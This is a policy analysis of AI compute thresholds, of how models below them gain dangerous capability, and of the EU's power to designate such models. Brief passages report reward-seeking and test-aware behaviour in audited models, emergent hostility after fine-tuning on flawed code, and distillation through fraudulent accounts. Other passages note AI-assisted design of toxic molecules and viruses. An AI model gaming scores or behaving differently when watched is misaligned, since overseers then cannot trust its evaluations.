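# Designating AI models below compute thresholds as high-risk: criteria and standards of evidence

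## What compute thresholds do and which models they leave out

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on stricter duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. The duties differ, but they center on assessing whether the model could cause large-scale harm, disclosing that assessment to a regulator or the public, and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers chose computation because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage when someone misuses it or it malfunctions.

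Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, however. A developer with better methods can train a dangerous model using less compute than the threshold. A regulator that finds such a model may want to designate it, which means applying the stricter duties to that specific model. Designation raises the questions of who may make the decision, what evidence it requires, and how the developer can contest it.

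### What developers count

The AI models these laws cover consist of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly while processing text, images or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.

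*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the most thorough defense of these thresholds, gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip. It performs up to 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips would take a little over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach the three American states' threshold of 10^26. Training takes longer in practice because chips run below full speed.

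Developers can estimate the total in two ways. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their speed that training used. The architecture-based method calculates the total from the model's design. As a rule of thumb, a language model that uses all its parameters on every step performs about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. EU rules allow an error of up to 30% in such estimates, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For this model, that margin runs from about 6 × 10^24 to about 12 × 10^24 FLOP, so two estimates within it could fall on different sides of the threshold.

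The total also depends on which computation counts. Developers first train a model in a long general run, called pre-training, then refine it with shorter runs on special data, called fine-tuning. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data among what EU providers must count. The state laws count the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler had advised counting pre-training alone. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case, while many companies repeat it on the same base model and would have to measure again each time. Because the EU and state rules also count work done after the original run, that work can push a model over the threshold.

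### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legal thresholds of this sort are common. The Federal Reserve applies heightened scrutiny to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, although a bank does not suddenly become more dangerous to the economy at exactly that size. A useful threshold needs a quantity that people can measure and that at least roughly tracks the lawmaker's concern.

Training compute is easy to measure because it is a single number and the developer already has the data for it. Companies budget their training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use before they start, whereas test scores exist only after training and user numbers only after release. This allows the state laws to count a company as a model's developer as soon as it begins training a model above the threshold. Outsiders can check the figure too, since the firm that rents out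 the chips can see how long they ran without looking inside the model.

Developers also cannot easily game a compute threshold. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts data, and better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. A company could train a model to do worse on a particular test without reducing its abilities, but if it cuts compute and keeps its methods the same, it gets a weaker model. Methods do improve, however, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute produces, keeps rising. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress, not circumvention. That is fair to developers, but the regulator still faces an equally capable model below the threshold, whatever the developer intended.

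Compute thresholds were also attractive because they tend to exempt developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run at 2024 prices costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Startups and university groups mostly spend far less. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, include the aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

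### The lines in law

An October 2023 executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, first gave the 10^26 threshold legal effect in the United States. The EU's AI Act then set a lower threshold of 10^25, and US state laws later returned to 10^26.

| Law | Compute line | Further condition for the heavier duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties from 2 August 2025; full enforcement powers from August 2026 |
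| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | 1 January 2027; published safety framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 |

As of December 2026, the EU and California thresholds are in effect and the other two take effect within weeks. Under the state laws, any developer that crosses 10^26 must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. Only a developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold, counting its affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statutes define such a risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people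 or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent third-party audit. The EU has no revenue condition. A provider, the EU AI Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

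The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has only a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied only to models that had cost more than 100 million dollars in compute. It also covered any model produced from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment of March 2026 deleted both provisions. Older descriptions of the law are still in circulation, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the cost test to New York four months after the amendment.

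Few models currently exceed the American thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models above the EU threshold is growing faster. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months, as experts and EU governments pressed for an update.

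### What "small" and "high-risk" mean

Under these laws, a model is small if its training compute is below the threshold, regardless of how many parameters it has. In everyday usage, a small model is one with few parameters. Because the thresholds differ, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is small in California and large in the EU.

Falcon 180B, an openly released model from 2023, has 180 billion parameters, far more than many better models. It is still small under all three state laws, because no model on the market in July 2024 had passed 10^26 operations. By the rule of thumb above, a model of its size would have to train on more than 90 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, is small for the same reason.

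The term "high-risk" causes more confusion because the EU's AI Act uses it in a technical sense unrelated to compute. Under Chapter III, an AI system is high-risk if people use it for a sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who receives a public service, so even a system built on a very modest model can qualify. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the versatile kind that other companies build products on. It has a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, for those whose capabilities or impact put them among the most powerful.

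Compute matters only in Chapter V of the EU AI Act, where it marks two levels. According to the European Commission, a model that can generate language or images counts as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 FLOP, and its provider then has basic duties such as complying with copyright law. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and imposes heavier duties. Even careful readers confuse the two levels. The law firm Crowell & Moring, for example, gives 10^25 as the threshold for all general-purpose models. People who propose reclassifying a small model as high-risk almost always mean the systemic-risk category or its American counterpart, the frontier model. Either designation applies to the model itself, regardless of which product uses it.

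### A first filter or a poor proxy

Two papers from 2024 framed the debate over compute thresholds. In one, Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended the thresholds for a limited purpose. They argued that compute correlates with how well a model predicts, prediction with capability, and capability with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, compute is only a very crude proxy for risk, but it can still sort models with little effort. They proposed using a threshold as an initial filter to exclude the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and select the rest for closer study. Tests of the remaining models' capabilities would then determine which safeguards they need. Environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before paying for a full risk assessment.

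In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted" and expected them to fail. Hooker argued that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a weak record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data and training methods had also let small models overtake large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Hooker also noted that training compute leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which can change what it can do.

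The leaderboard evidence is suggestive but indirect. It ranks models by parameters, while the laws use FLOP. It measures general ability rather than the ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and almost every model on it was far below either legal threshold. It does show that size is a poor guide when models differ in age and method, and regulators will always have to review a mix of old and new models from many developers.

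The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Both treat compute as a poor proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler cite Hooker on this point. They differ on what a threshold is for. If crossing it only triggers a notification and some testing, a rough measure is good enough, because the testing corrects the mistakes. Hooker's objection is strongest when the threshold alone decides how a model is treated, as it often does for models below it. The state laws include 10^26 in their definition of a frontier model, so a developer with no model above that threshold has no duties under them. The EU rules are more flexible because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25.

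*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which scholars wrote at the request of California's governor, took a position close to Heim and Koessler's a year later. It advised against using compute alone and suggested that compute might serve best as an easy first screen. The scholars were also wary of thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build very influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. California nonetheless adopted thresholds for both compute and revenue. The debate has since shifted from whether compute is a good measure to what regulators should do about the models that compute thresholds miss.

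### Two ways to be wrong

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models or burden harmless ones. Lowering it reduces the first error and increases the second, and raising it does the reverse. Hooker described how a threshold set too low subjects too many models to scrutiny every year, while one set too high has little practical effect. Where compute ranks models wrongly, no threshold can separate them correctly. If Falcon 180B took more compute to train than Llama-3 8B, as its size suggests, then any threshold between them covers Falcon, the weaker model, and misses Llama.

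Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models as training methods improve, and it captures more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so more firms will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP than when the EU chose that figure.

California's legislators knew that SB 53 might leave out dangerous models. California Assembly staff recorded that legislators had responded to objections by removing models below the compute threshold from the bill and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The enacted text includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

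Wrongly including a harmless model is also easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. When a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer pays for tests, the tests find little, and the regulator can relax the requirements. A dangerous model below the threshold triggers no tests or notification, so the regulator learns of it only from someone who had no duty to look.

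## How models below the threshold become dangerous

Reaching a given capability takes less and less compute, so a developer can train a model below a legal threshold today that matches one from above it a year or two ago. Better training methods are the most general cause. Developers can also add capability with little extra compute after the main training run, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or concentrate training on a dangerous subject. Recent models often combine these techniques, so the gains overlap, and multiplying their separate estimates would exaggerate the total. Tools and extra computation during use raise capability further.

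### Algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took C0 FLOP to train, and the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a developer with up-to-date methods needs only

C(t) = C0 / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates g at about 6. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, needs about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. Solving the formula for t gives the time it takes a capability's compute requirement to fall below a threshold. A capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP, the American states' threshold, needs a tenth of that after about 15 months.

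Ho and colleagues had to solve a measurement problem before they could estimate g. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, wear out within a year or two because models reach the top score, so no single test covers a long period. They fitted a common scale to 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. Each model got a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then assumed that

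capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k they needed models of different sizes that shared one training recipe. Only three families had enough public data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore let ln(F) fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing the compute by about 6.

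The estimate of k is the weak point. The Llama models imply a yearly factor of 5, Llama 2 a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, with confidence intervals running from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

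Other researchers disagree just as widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected published estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 a year, and its author settled on a best guess of 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed the number to forecast whether AI research could speed itself up, and found that sources differed on it by an order of magnitude. For a regulator, the spread changes the time available:

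| Yearly factor g | Source | Compute to match a 10^25 capability after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's 80% range | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40 months |
| 3 | Low end of Barnett's range | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 12 months |
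| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, counting gains from training after the main run. The median line showed a 16-fold improvement per year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. This "catch-up" rate is the measure closest to a regulator's concern, which is how much less compute a second company needs to reproduce what the first one achieved. It is also the noisiest measure, because each line is based on a handful of models.

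Smaller developers may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs in small experiments and found that the new designs' advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI's summary puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The results imply algorithmic progress of only 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

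None of these studies measured models' ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates g. A regulator can use the formula to estimate when to start checking models of a given size, but not to establish that any one of them is dangerous.

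### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This can add a lot of capability with little compute.

The clearest public evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The article uses pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. If two models have the same loss but one ends up far more capable, the difference must come from something that happened later. The table gives the figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*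 (2026), a Chinese news article. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that merges many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

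OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that the best score rose by about 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the gap between o1 and GPT-4o equals about a year of progress across the industry. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a much lower score.

The two companies measured loss on different text, so the loss column can only be used to compare models from the same company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that the capability scores came from different test configurations. Some of o1's advantage also comes from computation at the time of use, because it reasons for longer while answering. The pattern still appears at both companies.

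Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind guess in an essay that the extra training behind o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. That training raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model.

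R1-Zero's training compute was less than half of even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning gives about 4 × 10^24.

Reinforcement learning may not always use so little compute. According to the Epoch AI essay, the compute developers used for it had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that had continued, reinforcement learning would soon have made up most of the total and, because the EU and the states count it, pushed more models over the thresholds. The essay also notes that developers often train a separate reward model to grade the attempts, and that the rules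 don't count the compute that goes into it.

Efficiency has outpaced that growth at at least one leading company. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same on social media and clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post argues that the wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

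The disclosure matters most for the American laws. A Claude model trained with just under 10^26 operations is exempt from the states' duties for individual models, even if it is among the most capable on the market, but it far exceeds the EU threshold. Kaplan also suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, though compute would remain essential for experiments and for producing data.

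According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold on its own had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. It expects the lower threshold to bring in more of its own models than its competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic's support for a rule it expects to affect it more than its rivals is more credible than an argument for an exemption would be.

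Smaller models may also be worse behaved. Anthropic published automated audits of four models that had similar training after pre-training. The audits scored misaligned behavior, meaning conduct the developer did not intend, so lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. According to Kaplan, a stronger base model generalizes better from training in good conduct, while heavy reinforcement learning on a weak base can teach it to chase high scores. The evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was the model most aware that it was being tested.

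Pre-training may be improving faster too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for its own models and found the loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Scores on capability tests have not accelerated as much. Better methods, more compute or both could explain the faster fall, so it does not give a new value for g, but it is a reason to doubt that g is constant.

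### Distillation

Distillation lets one developer benefit from the compute that another has used. The developer collects a large set of questions or tasks, runs a strong "teacher" model on them, and trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce the outputs. A company that owns the teacher can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which carry more information than the finished text. An outsider usually sees only the text, including any reasoning the teacher shows, and trains the student on that.

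Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can save a lot of compute. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early model distilled from Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Companies now routinely distill their own models. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one called Behemoth.

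In 2025 Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* how little data an outsider may need to improve an existing model. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions from a pool of about 59,000 and collected worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on those solutions for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also controlled how long it reasoned. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 45%.

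The 26 minutes of training used about seven chip-hours, which cost a few tens of dollars to rent. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, one 400,000th of the EU's threshold. But the result depended on the student's earlier pre-training, which took far more compute, around 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule. This limits what can be concluded from the experiment. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much new knowledge, so the base model probably already knew most of the mathematics and the examples taught it to reason at length. A student whose base model knows little about a dangerous subject would need much more data.

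In February 2026, Anthropic described distillation on a far larger scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for about 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The exchanges focused on Claude's strongest areas, such as reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic warned that the resulting models might lack the safeguards it builds into Claude.

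Those figures measure how much the accounts took from Claude, not how much capability the student models gained. All three companies had strong models and training methods of their own, so outsiders cannot tell how much the distilled data contributed. Anthropic also competes with all three.

In the EU, the compute used in running the teacher to produce training data counts towards the student's total, as synthetic data generation under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The compute used to train the teacher is not among the items that providers have to add up, and according to the Epoch AI essay, rules generally ignore it. A regulator might argue that it should count because the AI Act covers all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities. The provider would reply that someone else trained the teacher, for another purpose, and that it has no way to know how much compute that took.

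Generating the training data counts toward the student model's total, but it takes far less compute than training the teacher. A model uses about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, a third of the compute needed to train on it. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token and each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens, generating the whole data set would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under 2% of the EU's threshold. Training the teacher may have taken 10^25 FLOP or more. A student can therefore acquire abilities that took more compute than the threshold to develop, while adding very little to its own total. New York's since-deleted clause on distilled models addressed this gap.

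### Narrow training on dangerous subjects

A general-purpose model needs so much compute because it has to learn about a wide range of subjects. A developer interested in one dangerous subject can train a model on that subject alone, and the relevant measure is then the amount of specialist data.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an extreme example. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, normally used a model that proposes new molecules and penalizes those it predicts to be toxic. For a security conference, its researchers made the model reward toxicity instead. In under six hours on a company server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The company made none of them, and the toxicity figures were predictions. Producing and delivering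 such a substance remains difficult, so the experiment shows only that the design step needs very little compute.

Biological models are larger, though still below every threshold in force. They learn from DNA or protein sequences as language models learn from text. Evo 2, a genome model that Brixi and colleagues described in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Under the six-operations rule, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train.

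These models can already help design working viruses. King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced viable viruses. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned the open-weight model on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting such sequences, but its ability to identify mutations that help a virus evade immunity was only modest. Predicting sequences falls far short of designing a dangerous virus, but the result shows that excluding data offers limited protection once anyone can modify a model.

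President Biden's rescinded executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one. Both ESM3 and Evo 2 exceeded it, but no current American or EU compute threshold replaces it. A genome model normally falls outside the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which usually cover only models that can generate language, images or video. California's definition of a frontier model covers only models trained on a broad data set and suited to a wide range of uses. Lowering either compute threshold would therefore generally not bring in a genome model.

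Narrow training can also change how a general model behaves. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning used negligible compute compared with the original training, so total compute would not distinguish the safe version from the harmful one.

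### How far small and open-weight models trail

The practical measure of all these effects is how long a frontier capability takes to reach cheaper models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In August 2025, it had estimated a lag of six to twelve months for models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

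Only the gaming-card figure is about models that are almost certainly below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model that fits on one card might have 30 billion parameters. Training it on even 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold. The leading open-weight models are much larger, and some may exceed it.

Both estimates rely on general benchmarks, so they may understate the gap in practice, since developers trying to catch up have a strong incentive to tune their models to well-known tests. The estimates also measure the distance to the best public model, while the leading companies hold stronger ones back. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 6.9 points above the best one it had released. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that is about six months of progress.

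If a dangerous ability appears in a public frontier model, the 2025 estimates suggest that a regulator may have only a few months before an open-weight model matches it, and a year or less before a model that runs on a home computer does. If a company finds the ability earlier, in an unreleased model, and reports it, the regulator gains several more months to prepare.

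## Who can designate a model and by what legal test

Among jurisdictions with compute thresholds, only the EU has a binding power to impose stricter duties on an individual model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model whatever its training compute. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can also designate a model, but the consequences are voluntary. California and New York have no procedure for designating individual models.

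### Routes into the EU's systemic-risk category

*Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools such as benchmarks. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those in point (a).

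The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets point (a). A model trained with less compute can also meet point (a) if it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Few providers are likely to reach that conclusion unprompted, because no particular test score triggers the duty to notify and notifying brings heavier obligations.

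The European Commission's *Article 52* says the Commission may designate a model itself if it becomes aware that the model presents systemic risks and nobody has notified it. *Recital 113*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that lawmakers had in mind both providers who fail to notify and models whose abilities nobody had recognized. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may also designate a model as equivalent under point (b), on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

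The power the Commission uses affects how the provider can respond. A provider that notifies the Commission may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider whose model the Commission designates as equivalent may later ask for a reassessment. Article 52 does not expressly offer either option to a provider whose model the Commission designated because the provider failed to notify.

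### The equivalence test

Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 111* repeats the definition and adds that deciding whether a model is equivalent should rest on an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the seven criteria. The right-hand column of the table below shows how each would usually affect the case for designating a small model.

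| Criterion | Effect on the case for designating a small model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Usually weakens it |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Size usually weakens it; high quality can strengthen it |
| (c) Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy use | Weakens it, because the model is below the threshold |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the current thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each | Can strengthen it if the model is very strong in one type |
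| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Usually the main support |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users | Strengthens it if the model is popular |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Strengthens it if the model is popular |

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account, but the Act gives them no weights and does not require a minimum number to be met. Low figures under (a) to (c) cannot by themselves prevent designation, because Recital 111 presents individual decisions as a complement to the compute threshold, and the power to make them would be nearly useless if modest compute ruled them out. A provider can still insist that the Commission discuss those figures and explain why the other criteria outweigh them.

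The phrase "capabilities or an impact" is also unclear, because point (a) of Article 51 refers only to capabilities and sets no level of impact for another model to equal. Recital 111 suggests that impact alone could be enough, since it treats significant impact on the EU market, due to a model's reach, as an alternative to high capability. In its published questions and answers, the European Commission also describes its designation power as a way to capture models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. On that reading, the Commission could designate a widely used model of ordinary ability.

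### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can act alone, but it also has 60 independent experts to warn it. According to the European Commission, most members of the scientific panel work in academia, and each serves a renewable term of 24 months. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" where it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- (a) a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union;
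- (b) a general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51.

An alert must give reasons, identify a contact point for the provider, describe the relevant facts and include any other information the panel considers relevant. The procedure is in a separate regulation, of which the Swedish consultancy Springflod publishes a copy. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of the 60, to vote for an alert. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert after sending it.

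Article 52(4) refers only to alerts under (a), although suspicion under (b) seems the natural basis for designating a model because it concerns the classification itself. Article 51 mentions alerts without distinguishing between the two, and Recital 113 describes them as a way to find models that the Commission may need to classify as posing systemic risk, which fits (b) better. A provider could argue that an alert based only on (b) cannot support a designation under Article 52(4). The argument would probably achieve little, because the Commission could adopt the panel's facts as its own and designate the model on its own initiative. A careful panel would still write its alert to satisfy both (a) and (b).

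An alert under (a) would not be enough for designation either, because a model can pose a concrete risk without equalling the most advanced models. The Commission must still apply Annex XIII before it designates the model.

An alert from the panel is useful mainly because it can help the Commission examine a model before deciding whether to designate it. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Article 92 allows evaluations to check whether a provider is complying with its duties, or to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the systemic-risk category. A small model that nobody has designated is not yet in that category. After an alert, however, Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigative powers to assess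 the matter the panel raised, once it has informed the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.

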